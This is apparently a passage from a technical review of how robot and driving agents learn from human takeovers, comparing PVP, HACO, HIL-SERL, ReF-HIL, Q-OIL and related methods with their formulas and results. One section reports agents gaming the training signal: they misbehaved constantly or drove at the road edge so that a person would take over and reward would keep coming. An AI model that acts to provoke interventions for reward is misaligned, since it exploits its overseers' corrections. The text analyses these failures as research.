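The learned function V scores a moment from the same kinds of measurement as the timing study, such as how directly the arm is moving towards a goal and how far away it is. Neighbouring states are therefore moments with similar motion relative to the goal, wherever on the board they occur. For a preference pair that puts moment a above moment b, the model's probability is

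$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{V(a)-V(b)}{0.1}\right),$$

so a lead of 0.1 gives a probability of 84%.

The pairs from after the intervention compare the correction with the path the robot had planned. One version compares the average scores of the two paths, which gives a single pair per correction. Another lines the paths up at 30 points and treats the correction as better at each one. This assumes that corrections improve on what they replace, but in the *Q-OIL* recordings the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

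The pairs from before the intervention follow one of the two rules described earlier, either "steadily worse" or "peak then drop". Wang and Fitzgerald tried each rule both with pairs of adjacent moments only and with pairs drawn from the whole stretch.

Inaction means something very different under the steadily-worse rule than under EIL. Suppose the recording has 100 steps before the person takes over. EIL with a 15-step window would label the first 85 good enough and the last 15 bad. Under the steadily-worse rule, the person already liked the second step less than the first but tolerated the decline until it had gone too far.

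### How well the learned values worked

The first test was to infer the goal. For each of about 2,500 possible positions on the board, the method recalculates the measurements as if that position were the goal and checks how probable this makes the preference pairs. A position is a more probable goal if it makes the pairs more probable. Training adjusts V until these probabilities form a narrow peak around the true goal, so it requires the true goal of every training example.

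A guess about the person's goal can be correct even if the labelling rule is partly wrong. Suppose the arm is heading for the blue hole and the person wants the red one. The motion looks steadily worse if the goal is red but fine if it is blue, so the assumption of steady decline fits red better, even if the person was happy with the first few seconds. A correct guess is good evidence that V has learned something about goals, but much weaker evidence that its scores are right for the seconds when the person did not intervene.

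The table shows how far the inferred probabilities were from the target peak, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. Spreading the probability evenly over the board would give about 2.8. The last column shows the results of the second test, predicting how many seconds remained before the person intervened.

| Preference pairs | Goal divergence, linear V | Goal divergence, nonlinear V | Timing error, nonlinear V |
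|---|---|---|---|
| Correction over plan, whole paths | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Correction over plan, point by point | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Steadily worse, adjacent moments | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Steadily worse, all pairs | 2.043 | 0.216 | 1.14 s |
| Peak then drop, adjacent moments | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| Peak then drop, all pairs | 2.884 | 0.500 | 1.20 s |

The choice between a linear and a nonlinear function mattered most. With point-by-point pairs, a weighted sum of the measurements had a divergence of 1.574, while a small neural network reached 0.073. For a peak of the right width, these figures correspond to missing the goal by about 5.3 and 1.1 centimetres. A weighted sum gives each measurement a single weight, so it can't represent, for example, that slowing down may be a good sign near the hole and a bad sign far from it.

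Using adjacent moments also worked better than using all pairs when V was nonlinear. Under the steadily-worse rule, goal divergence was 0.159 with adjacent moments and 0.216 with all pairs, though the confidence intervals overlap. The difference in timing error is clearer, at 0.94 seconds compared with 1.14.

An error of 0.94 seconds is hard to judge. A separate network makes the prediction from up to ten seconds of scores, and Wang and Fitzgerald don't compare it with a network that predicts directly from the motion measurements. Even scores learned only from what happened after interventions gave an error of 1.18 seconds, so much of the accuracy may come from the measurements and the separate network. The scores used for timing also depend on the true goal, which a robot at work would usually have to guess.

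Wang and Fitzgerald then used two separate functions, one trained on the steadily-worse pairs from before the intervention and the other on the point-by-point pairs from after it. Together, the two functions did well on both tests. They weren't significantly better than the best single function on either test, but they were significantly better on both than a version of MILE that Wang and Fitzgerald had adapted to learn values (p < 0.001). Since the original MILE learns a policy, this result doesn't show which method would train a better robot.

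The most relevant test for generalisation used training and test sets with no participants in common. Compared with a split where the same people could appear in both sets, none of the functions trained on preference pairs did significantly worse on goal inference, but the adapted MILE did. On timing, only the point-by-point function got significantly worse. The learned values therefore generalise to new trajectories and new people, at least with the same robot, board and shapes.

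The participants' own valuations can't be observed, so it's unknown whether the scores are right at each moment. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't train a policy on the scores. If the steadily-worse rule overrates the moments when the arm has just started to move, a robot trained on these scores might hesitate at the start.

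## Spreading human labels through value learning in driving agents

A driving system can learn from the seconds when a person did not intervene, even if it doesn't know why. Those seconds still show which states led to which, and value backup needs only these transitions to pass the person's judgement from a corrected state back to the states before it.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method based on this, called Proxy Value Propagation (PVP). PVP learns a value function and a policy that chooses the actions with the highest values. It has no reward model and uses no reward in training.

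### Two buffers and two losses

During training, a person watches the agent drive in a simulator and holds down a button to take over. While the agent drives, the system stores each step (the state, the agent's action and the next state) in a novice buffer. While the person drives, it stores each step in a human buffer, together with the action the agent would have taken. Only the person's action reaches the car, so nobody finds out where the agent's action would have led.

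The human buffer supplies the labels. The person's action a_h should have a value of +1, and the action it replaced, a_n, should have a value of −1:

$$J_{\text{label}} = \big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2.$$

Steps from both buffers also go into a TD loss, which is the usual one with the reward left out:

$$J_{\text{TD}} = \big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big)^2.$$

Here Q̂ is a slightly delayed copy of the critic. Each training batch draws equally from the two buffers, so the labels keep their weight as interventions become rarer.

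In the mountain-road example, ordinary TD learning undid a value the trainer had written into the critic. PVP prevents this by refitting the labels at every update, although the TD loss still shifts the fitted values. If the two losses have equal weight, the value of the person's action settles halfway between 1 and the discounted value of the next state.

PVP also needs a weaker assumption about inaction than EIL, which labels most uncorrected steps as good enough. Peng and colleagues say that steps without an intervention match human preferences, but neither of PVP's losses labels those steps. If the person looks away for a few seconds, PVP misses some labels but doesn't gain any false ones.

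### How a label travels back

Suppose a car passes through four states, A, B, C and D, and γ is 0.9. The person takes over in D, so their action there has a value of 1 and the agent's has a value of −1. Ignoring for now the TD loss on the labelled action, driving from C to D gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Driving from B to C gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and driving from A to B gets 0.729. The three actions leading to D now have positive values, although the person only judged what happened in D.

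Including the TD loss on the labelled action lowers all four numbers. If the drive ends right after D, the next value is 0 and the labelled value settles at 0.5, so the earlier states get 0.45, 0.405 and about 0.36. If the person keeps driving for a long time, each labelled state leads to another one, and the labelled values settle at about 0.91.

The −1 doesn't propagate to earlier states. The backup uses the value of the best action in D, so C would still get 0.9 if the label on the agent's action were −100. (If the backup averaged the two actions instead, C would get 0.) The −1 discourages the agent from repeating the rejected action in D, and generalisation may discourage similar actions in similar states, but C's value doesn't reflect that the agent was about to make a mistake.

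In practice, this is only approximately true early in training. A car can choose from infinitely many steering angles, so Peng and colleagues use TD3 for the driving tasks. In this algorithm, the policy supplies the action that should be best. Until the policy has learned to prefer the person's action in D, the value that reaches C can be as low as −0.9.

Suppose the car can enter a car park where nobody has ever intervened, and never returns from it to a road where somebody has. Every TD update sets the values there to 0.9 times other values in the car park. If they all start at 0.5, they fall to 0.17 after ten rounds of updates and approach 0. This happens whether the car parks well or hits the pillars. A value of 0 therefore means that no human label lies ahead, not that the driving is mediocre.

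If one action at B leads towards D and another leads into the car park, the first has a value of 0.81 and the second 0, so the policy chooses the first. "Nearby" means close in time. The sooner the car can get from a state to a place where a person showed what to do, the higher that state's value. This is useful if the corrected bend is on the way to the destination. But the agent's own mistake may have led to the takeover, and then the person's correction can raise the value of the mistake.

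How far a label's influence spreads depends on the discount factor γ. The experiments used 0.99, and the two main driving simulators ran at ten steps per second, so a label five seconds ahead is weighted by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. With a γ of 0.9, the weight would be only about 0.005.

### Why a reward of +1 failed

A more obvious design would give the agent a reward of +1 for the person's action and −1 for its own rejected action, but only the +1 is usable. A TD update requires the state that followed an action, and the rejected action was never taken. Going back to try it could be dangerous outside a simulator. The agent would therefore receive only the +1, at every step the person drives.

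Peng and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, and the policy learned nothing no matter how much the person intervened. The agent could collect the most reward by misbehaving constantly, so the person always had to take control. They give no figures, but the incentive is the same as for the car that parks on the rewarded line. With γ at 0.9, having a person drive forever has a value of 10, while driving perfectly without help has a value of 0. With PVP's labels, the value of the person's action stays at about 1 or below, however long the person drives.

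Using values instead of rewards doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, a forerunner of PVP. HACO also raises the value of the person's action, lowers the value of the rejected action, and spreads both by TD learning without a reward. It has a second value function that adds up the expected penalties for future interventions, and the policy is trained to keep this total low. When Li and colleagues removed this second function, the agent drove straight at the edge of the road, apparently because that made the person take over, and its test success rate was 0%.

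PVP has no separate cost for interventions. One difference that may protect it becomes clear when the label loss is multiplied out:

$$J_{\text{label}} = 2\big(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\big) + Q(s,a_h)^2 + Q(s,a_n)^2 + 2.$$

HACO uses only the first term, up to a constant factor. Moving the two values further apart always makes that term smaller, so without the squared terms the values can grow without limit. The squared terms stop this growth at 1 and −1. When Peng and colleagues left them out of PVP, the values became much larger, and those of the actions the car took became harder to tell apart from those of the actions the agent proposed. In a town simulated in CARLA, the success rate fell from 73% to 27%.

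Peng and colleagues think unbounded values also explain why HACO succeeded on 0% of test drives with a gamepad, compared with 92% for PVP. People tend to push a gamepad's stick all the way, which produces extreme steering, and HACO can keep raising the value of these actions. On a straight road in CARLA, where steering should stay close to zero, HACO's agents steered less steadily the longer they trained. This looks like a correction spreading to places where nobody would want it, although HACO and PVP differ in other ways too.

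### What value backup added

The main tests used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads, and CARLA. In MetaDrive, the agent trained on 50 scenes with heavy traffic and obstacles, then drove without supervision through 50 new scenes. In CARLA, training and testing used the same town. The table also includes HG-DAgger and another copying method, intervention weighted regression (IWR), which gives extra weight to actions from interventions.

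| Method | MetaDrive: steps driven by the person | MetaDrive: test success | CARLA: steps driven by the person | CARLA: test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | 14,600 | 85.7% | 6,600 | 73% |
| PVP without the TD loss | 13,500 | 22.0% | – | – |
| PVP without the agent's own data | – | – | 4,200 | 33% |
| PVP without balanced sampling | – | – | 2,800 | 33% |
| PVP with the simulator's reward added | 12,800 | 75.5% | 4,400 | 47% |
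| IWR | 35,800 | 46.5% | 5,700 | 60% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 4.5% | 6,800 | 47% |

The second row is the most relevant. Without the TD loss, a correction can change values at unlabelled states only through generalisation in the network. The result suggests that with generalisation alone, the agent could finish about one drive in five, and that most of full PVP's success came from value backup. This fits Bengio and colleagues' Atari experiments, in which the critics generalised little. The agent without the TD loss still had an average return of 252, compared with 354 for full PVP. Because the return mostly reflects distance covered, the agent probably got a good part of the way on many drives but rarely reached the destination.

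The CARLA results support the same conclusion. When Peng and colleagues discarded the data from the agent's own driving, PVP did worse than both methods that simply copy the person. The labels alone apparently gave little advantage there, and the unlabelled steps seem to have made them useful by connecting them to other states on the road.

Balanced sampling matters because only the labels keep the values away from 0. In the run without it, the person drove for 2,800 of 24,000 steps, so by the end an average batch would have been only about 12% human data, compared with 50% under balanced sampling. Peng and colleagues describe agents that forgot how to pull away at the start of a drive even though the person had shown them several times, because pulling away takes so few steps.

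The comparison in CARLA doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the amount of human data also differed. The full method had 6,600 steps of human driving, while the version without balanced sampling had less than half as many. A person responds to how the agent drives, so changing the algorithm also changes the training data. In MetaDrive, the runs with and without the TD loss had much closer amounts of human data, which makes that comparison more convincing.

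Across repeated runs of full PVP, Peng and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in MetaDrive and 8 in CARLA. They apparently ran each reduced version only once because human time was limited. Single runs with people can vary a lot. Li and colleagues reported 83% success for HACO in MetaDrive, averaged over three runs, whereas Peng and colleagues got 35.5% for it with a steering wheel. The two papers give identical scores for some standard reinforcement-learning methods, so the task was probably the same. The drop of 64 points without the TD loss is larger than this gap, but one run is weak evidence for the exact size of the drop.

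Each result also comes from the best checkpoint, the saved version of the agent that scored highest in testing, which inflates the success rates. All the single-run success rates in CARLA are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test drives per checkpoint. With 15 drives per checkpoint, an agent with a true success rate of 50% at each of 20 checkpoints would score about 74% on average at its best one. The same rule applied to every method, so it doesn't explain why PVP came out ahead, but it makes small differences unreliable and can hide an agent that gets worse later in training.

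Success is only indirect evidence that the learned values are right. Peng and colleagues plotted the values over the course of training and found a clear gap between the values of the actions the car took and those of the actions the agent proposed. This shows that the critic learned to separate the two kinds of action, but not whether a value of 0.8 on an uncorrected stretch of road is right.

Adding the simulator's reward didn't help in either simulator. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. The reward and the labels may also have conflicted in scale, since arriving at the destination earned 10 points and every metre of progress added more, while the labels set the value of the best human action at 1.

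### When the person's action is poor

PVP cannot check whether the person's action was good. If the person swerves too hard in D, the swerve still gets a value of +1, and C, B and A still get 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human actions damage learning, and refer to an appendix on the subject. The appendix proves a limit on mistakes during training but doesn't include an experiment with poor supervisors. Let κ be the probability of a bad action that the person lets pass, ε the probability that the person's own action is bad, and ψ the share of steps on which they intervene. The expected number of bad actions, with later ones discounted, is then at most

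$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the person lets bad actions pass on 1% of steps, drives on 37% of steps, and makes a mistake on 2% of the steps they drive. The limit is then (0.01 + 0.0074)/0.01, or 1.74. If the person makes mistakes on 10% of the steps they drive, the limit rises to 4.7. A car that did something bad at every step would reach 100. The limit applies to the person and agent driving together, not to the agent driving alone after learning from the person's mistakes.

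Li and colleagues report that people usually slowed the car down when they intervened to keep it safe, and that agents trained with HACO then drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. Braking was right in the states where people intervened, but the agents also braked where it wasn't needed.

Inconsistent actions cause problems even when each one is reasonable. In MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms and doors, the agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it and has no memory. According to the code notes from metadriverse, the group behind PVP, its demonstrator always went anticlockwise around the room until reaching the door. Suppose the person instead turns left in one position and right in another that looks the same to the agent. If "left" is labelled +1 the first time and −1 the second, its value settles at 0.

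The same thing can happen midway through a takeover. The agent's proposed action gets a −1 at every step until the person lets go, even if the agent has begun to propose what the person is doing. When the two actions are nearly the same, the labels cancel out.

If the person reacts late, the −1 can land on the wrong action, because the agent may already be steering back to safety. PVP doesn't model this delay. Li and colleagues dealt with it by making the penalty for an intervention depend on how much the agent's action differed from the person's, and applying it only at the first step of a takeover. When they used a fixed penalty instead, the agent learned to stay where it started.

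### From simulated cars to real robots

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) adapts PVP for a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. PVP4Real, the adapted version, keeps PVP's labels and TD loss but also trains the policy to copy the person's actions directly. A correction can therefore affect the robot's behaviour in other states through the policy's generalisation as well as through the critic.

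The delivery robot had to drive down a corridor using colour and depth images, and both robots had to follow a walking person using the position and size of a box drawn around the person in the camera image. Each policy started from scratch and trained for 2,000 steps, about seven minutes of supervision. For comparison, the researchers trained another policy only to copy human actions, using about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts.

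| Test | Copying alone | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight down the corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop when a person suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |
| Follow a person making a sharp turn (four-legged robot) | 0% | 100% |

The sharp turn is the most interesting case because the person being followed never made one during training. The robot that only copied human actions lost sight of the person and turned the wrong way. Peng, Liu and Zhou explain that the person almost never leaves the camera's view when a human operator steers, so copying gave the robot no examples of recovering. With PVP4Real, the robot made its own mistakes during training, and the operator showed it how to recover.

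This explanation depends more on where the human data came from than on how the labels spread. The robot experiments didn't include a run without the TD loss, so we can't tell how much value backup contributed. In a MetaDrive comparison with eight repetitions, PVP4Real needed fewer interventions than PVP. The supervisor in that comparison was a trained driving policy, which took over whenever the agent chose an action that the policy itself would have been very unlikely to choose. Both methods used value backup, so the improvement is evidence for adding direct copying.

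*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) and *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) keep the reward-free backup but replace each single value with a probability distribution, so the critic can also represent uncertainty about the outcome. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) outperformed PVP by copying corrections onto predicted future states.

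## When a human rescue raises the value of the mistake before it

PVP learns without a reward, so value backup can pass on only the person's labels. A robot arm that plugs in cables or presses memory cards into a circuit board can usually also learn from a reward for finishing the task. Value backup passes this reward to every step that led to success. If a person had to rescue the attempt, those steps include the mistake that made the rescue necessary.

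### A reward that comes only at success

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms on such tasks with a system called HIL-SERL. Later work often modifies this system or uses it for comparison. HIL-SERL learns a critic and a policy from camera images, and its reward comes from a classifier that recognises success. To train the classifier, an operator steers the arm for about five minutes and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of everything else. The classifier is a reward model, but corrections don't change it, so they affect other states only through the critic and the policy.

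While the robot practises, the operator can take over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the arm in three dimensions. One buffer holds all the practice data, including the corrections. A second holds 20 to 30 demonstrations and a copy of every correction, and each training batch draws equally from the two. The critic trains on the ordinary TD loss, this time with the reward included. Its target is r + γQ̂(s′,a′), where Q̂ is a delayed copy of the critic and a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state. The critic learns the value of a correction as it does for any other action, from the reward that follows, and no term in the loss represents the person's disapproval.

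HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies trained only to imitate a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7%. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators not to keep giving long interventions that end in success, because they make the critic overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable.

### How a mistake earns 0.77

Suppose the robot tilts a memory card while lowering it. The operator takes over, straightens the card and presses it in, completing the task five steps after the mistake. With a reward of 1 for success and a γ of 0.95, the return from the mistake is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. If the robot had kept the card straight and finished in three steps, the return would have been 0.86. If nobody had stepped in and the card had jammed, the return would have been 0. Because of the rescue, the mistake's return in the training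 data is only slightly lower than that of a correct insertion.

The figure of 0.77 is correct only for the robot and the operator working together, at least until the robot learns to straighten the card by itself.

The amount of this credit that reaches HIL-SERL's critic depends on the policy, because the TD target for the mistake uses the action the policy would take next, not the operator's. The credit arrives too early if the critic generalises the high value of the operator's action to the action the policy would have taken.

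Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, address this fault directly with a method called PACT. PACT first looks for the stretch where things went wrong. It learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along a task is, assuming that progress in a demonstration rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the estimate drops before an intervention, PACT lowers the TD targets y in that stretch:

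$$y'_t = y_t - \omega(t)\,\max\big(\hat Q(s_h,a_r) - \hat Q(s_h,a_h),\,0\big).$$

Here s_h is the intervened state, a_h the person's action and a_r the robot's. The weight ω rises to 1 towards the end of the stretch. If the critic scores the robot's action 0.8 and the person's 0.6, the target for a late mistake falls from 0.77 to 0.57. But if the critic scores the person's action higher, PACT subtracts nothing from the target.

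On five real-robot tasks, PACT succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. People controlled the robot for 32.3% of the steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the person's action, so the lower targets don't account for the whole gain.

### A value reference that excludes rescued mistakes

Ranking one action above another doesn't determine how high either should score, so the person's action can rank first and still score far too low. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a minimum score in *ReF-HIL*. They train a second, separate critic and policy on demonstrations and on takeovers that the person continued until success. They use only the part of each takeover under human control, so the data excludes the robot's mistake that led to it. They also train this second critic and policy on attempts that ended in a state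 the operator marked as unrecoverable.

For any state, the second policy gives a reference action a_ref, and the second critic gives that action's value, I(s). The main critic splits its own estimate into two parts,

$$Q(s,a) = B(s) + \Delta A(s,a),$$

where B is the value of the reference action and ΔA is how much better or worse another action is. (ReF-HIL learns a separate value for each number of remaining steps, which these formulas omit.) Two losses then apply the human data:

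$$\max\big(I(s) - B(s),\,0\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\big(c + \Delta A(s,a_{\text{pre}}),\,0\big).$$

The first raises B when it is below the reference value but lets it go higher. The second applies to a_pre, the robot's actions in up to ten steps before each intervention. It pushes their values at least c below the value of the reference action, where c is the penalty for one step.

In the memory-card example, suppose the main critic gives the reference action a value of only 0.5 and the tilting action 0.77. With a c of 0.05, the second loss pushes the value of tilting down towards 0.45, while the first pulls the reference action up towards its proper value of 0.86. Once the reference action reaches 0.86, tilting can return to 0.77 without ranking first. Its value is still higher than the robot could earn alone, but it no longer leads the policy to choose tilting.

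The ten-step window, about one second of motion, is a form of relabelling. Like EIL's window, it misses the start of a mistake if the person waits too long to intervene, and an unnecessary intervention marks down ten good steps. For unrecoverable states, ReF-HIL sets the value to the total penalty for all remaining steps instead of relying on ranking, and value backup passes this low value to the steps that led there.

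The last component is the Human Action Fence, a learned region around the actions people take. A network H(s,a) gives high scores to actions close to human ones in similar states, and an action lies inside the fence if

$$H(s,a) \ge 0.9\,H(s,a_{\text{ref}}).$$

Outside it, ReF-HIL replaces the learned advantage with a penalty:

$$Q(s,a) = B(s) - \big(c + \lVert a - a_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\big).$$

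An action far from anything people have done therefore can't outrank the reference just because the network extrapolated a high value for it. Extrapolation poses the same danger for these actions as for the unvisited states beyond the cliff edge.

The boundary is closer to the human action in states where people agree. H is a smoothed map of human actions, built from Gaussian bumps of width σ. In one dimension, if everyone takes the same action in a state, the boundary is 0.46σ from that action. If their actions vary around a reference action with a standard deviation of σ, the boundary is 0.65σ from the reference.

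### What ReF-HIL achieved, and which parts mattered

Luo, Wang and colleagues tested ReF-HIL on five real tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each. It reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, not counting pretraining. The table shows how often the final policies succeeded in 60 unassisted attempts.

| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 86.7% | 16.7% |
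| Unscrew a bottle cap | 100% | 76.7% | 1.7% |
| Install a gear | 95.0% | 38.3% | 6.7% |
| Pick up a plug and insert it | 91.7% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Route two cable branches | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% |

HIL-SERL's scores here are far below the 100% reported in its own paper. Training time probably explains part of the difference, so the table is better evidence that ReF-HIL learns quickly than that HIL-SERL can't learn these tasks.

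Removing the value reference and the ranking loss together lowered success on every task. Success on cable routing fell from 95.0% to 46.7%. Removing only the fence lowered cable routing success by 18.3 points, but on the gear task it raised success from 95.0% to 100% and roughly halved the average length of an attempt. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that a task needing only small adjustments gains little from the fence, which may hold the policy back if people's corrections are inconsistent.

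They also checked the critic's values directly, which few studies of interventions do. For a 57-step cable-routing attempt that the robot had completed alone late in training, they compared the critic's value at each step with the return the robot went on to earn. After about five minutes of training, the average error was 0.136 with the human reference and 0.648 without it. Without the reference, the critic was roughly right near the end of the task but valued the earlier steps far too low. The reference had already brought those early values much closer to the returns, although some were too high at first. This is good evidence that human experience improved values in states where nobody had intervened, but it comes from a single attempt.

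Another test added a penalty for differing from the reference action inside the fence. After about 70 minutes, that version succeeded 45% of the time on cable routing, compared with 90% for ordinary ReF-HIL. Each figure comes from one training run. The policy trained only on human data reached 65%, so the penalty seems to have kept the robot from improving on what people showed it.

### Corrections that don't bring the robot closer to success

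PACT assumes that the person's action is better than the one it replaced. *Q-OIL* gives reasons to doubt this. In its recordings of people supervising simulated robots, people controlled the robots for about 40,000 steps, and the paper scores these steps too with the values of a well-trained policy.

The value did not consistently rise during corrections. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from success than when it started, and in 83% it made slower progress than the trained policy would have. The remaining route to success was on average 3.16 times as long after a correcting action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations.

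The robots' final policies also tended to choose other actions in the same states, and those actions had higher values. Yet people and robots succeeded about equally often, in roughly 70–80% of attempts. The paper attributes this to people and robots finding different solutions. If a person grasps an object from the left and the robot has learned to grasp it from the right, spreading the person's correction to the robot's states could pull the gripper towards the middle, where neither grasp works.

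These numbers may understate people's skill at the task. The trained policy does the task in its own way, and its critic may undervalue a good approach that the policy rarely tried. People also had to work through a SpaceMouse and two camera views, and they couldn't rotate the gripper.

But even moderate noise matters when corrections spread to other states. If the human action is better than the robot's 60% of the time, about the middle of the range in these recordings, a rule that copies one correction to its neighbours would copy a wrong ranking 40% of the time. However, spreading can also reduce the noise. If 25 corrections in similar states are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time. A network that generalises between those states does something like this averaging. Averaging can't remove a habit that all the corrections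 share, such as always grasping from the left.

*Q-OIL* proposes a method that treats corrections as suggestions about where to explore. The method adds a bonus b to the reward at every step under human control, which creates a new version of the rescue problem. With a b of 0.5 and a γ of 0.95, ten steps of human control would be worth about 4 in bonuses, far more than the reward of 1 for success, and an ordinary critic would pass that value back to the mistake before the takeover.

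*Q-OIL* therefore uses two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other guides the policy and learns from the target

$$r + b + \gamma\,\hat Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

with b set to 0 when the robot is in control. The future value comes from the task critic, so no bonus can travel back to an earlier step. It can still reach similar states and actions through generalisation, which the paper regards as useful for exploration. In a 20 × 20 grid, a version with a single critic spread the bonus over all the states it had visited and got stuck on the way to the goal. The version with two critics reached it.

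Using two critics doesn't remove the original 0.77, because the task critic still passes the success reward back through the rescue. *Q-OIL* keeps the bonus from making the problem worse. On three real-robot tasks, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the methods it was compared with.

### How far from the person's action a correction counts

If corrections are useful but often imperfect, a method needs a rule for how closely the policy should follow them. Three other methods from 2026 use very different rules. Suppose that on one joint of the arm, the robot proposed a movement of 0 and the person made a movement of 1.

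| Method | Where the correction acts on the policy | Movements it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Q | The state where it happened | Exactly 1, or the policy's own choice if that has a higher value |
| OHP-RL | Intervened states | 1 or anything beyond it |
| BEE | Every state used in training | About 0.9 to 1.1 if corrections to this joint are consistent, about 0.7 to 1.3 if they vary three times as much |

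All three methods can still affect other states through the policy's own generalisation. None of the three papers tests either of the other methods. All three compare against HIL-SERL, but its success rate ranges from 0% to 100% across their tasks. The success rates therefore can't show which approach is best.

The all-or-nothing rule comes from *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026). At each stored state, the critic scores the recorded action and the one the policy would take now, and the policy learns to imitate the higher-scoring action. Distance doesn't affect the choice. A correction counts in full until the policy's own action scores higher, and then it stops counting.

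This makes the critic's values especially important. The critic learns from recorded returns instead of TD targets, so it gives a rescued mistake the full 0.77. The method doesn't record who chose an action, so the old mistake is as eligible for imitation as a correction. Luo, Wang and colleagues point out the same weakness. Attempts that fail without a rescue would help by lowering the critic's average. If half the attempts containing this mistake returned 0, its value would drop to 0.39.

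On a real USB-insertion task, Max-Q still reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach its peak. Misplaced credit evidently didn't prevent learning there. Wang and Wang plan experiments to separate the critic's effect from the imitation rule's, but report no results yet.

OHP-RL uses a correction mainly as a direction. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, train the policy at intervened states with the loss

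$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_h\rVert - \lVert a - a_r\rVert\big),$$

where a is the policy's current action, a_h the person's and a_r the rejected one. In the example, this difference is 1 at a movement of 0, falls to −1 at a movement of 1, and stays at −1 for any larger movement. Overshooting the person's action therefore costs nothing, and the task reward has to decide how far to go.

This should help when people give only rough corrections. In one experiment, where the robot's task was to move a sandbag, operators moved the robot to a safe area instead of back towards the task. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of SiLRI, which relies more on imitation, fell from 66% to 30%.

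The gate β, a number between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction counts in each state. At intervened states, training moves β towards a target that is larger when the critic assigns a higher value to the person's action than to the policy's current one. At states without an intervention, training moves β towards 0. Because the gate is a neural network, training on those states also weakens the correction at similar intervened states. If the gate can't distinguish two equally common states with targets of 0.5 and 0, it settles at 0.25 for both.

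On a bell-pressing task, a fixed gate of 0.5 led to 76% success. A learned gate with a constant target of 0.5 at intervened states reached 100%. The full method also reached 100% and was somewhat faster. Pushing the gate towards 0 at uncorrected states therefore appears to explain more of the improvement in success than the critic's judgement of the correction does, although this is only one task.

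BEE goes furthest in applying corrections to states where nobody intervened. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, start with a frozen vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that proposes movements from images and instructions. A second network learns from people's corrections to predict how a person would change any proposal, and how much such changes vary in each of the D dimensions of the action. The policy should then satisfy

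$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le 0.3,$$

where â is the predicted human action and σ_i the predicted standard deviation in dimension i. If every dimension uses an equal share of the limit, the policy can move 0.55 standard deviations from the prediction. For the joint in the example, that gives a range of 0.89 to 1.11 with a σ of 0.2, and 0.67 to 1.33 with a σ of 0.6. The limit is soft, so the policy can exceed it at a cost.

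Zhao and colleagues found that human corrections to a robot plugging in a phone charger varied about three times as much in some joints of the arm as in others. A single limit for the whole arm would be too loose for some joints or too tight for others. In a task of hanging up a bag of snacks, BEE reached 85% success with separate limits, starting from a model that had never succeeded. Replacing the separate limits with a single one sharply reduced success.

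In the charger task, training the pretrained model to imitate the operator's corrections lowered its success rate from 90% to 63.3%, while BEE raised it to 100%. But BEE depends on predicting what a person would have done in states where nobody acted, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates of variation are less reliable where corrections are sparse.

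## Copying a correction onto predicted future states

BEE predicts what a person would do in states where nobody acted. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* describes a simpler method, PPL, which assumes that the person would repeat their action. When someone takes over, PPL predicts where the agent's action would have led. At each of the first few predicted states, it records that the person's action is better than the agent's.

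PPL trains the policy directly on these records, without a reward model or value function. It therefore tests relabelling as a way to spread corrections, but its results are not evidence about learned rewards. A neighbouring state here is close in time, but on a path the car never took because the person intervened.

### From a preview to preference pairs

Once a second, the agent proposes an action, and the system simulates the agent repeating it for the next ten steps. The person sees this path as dots on the screen and takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road.

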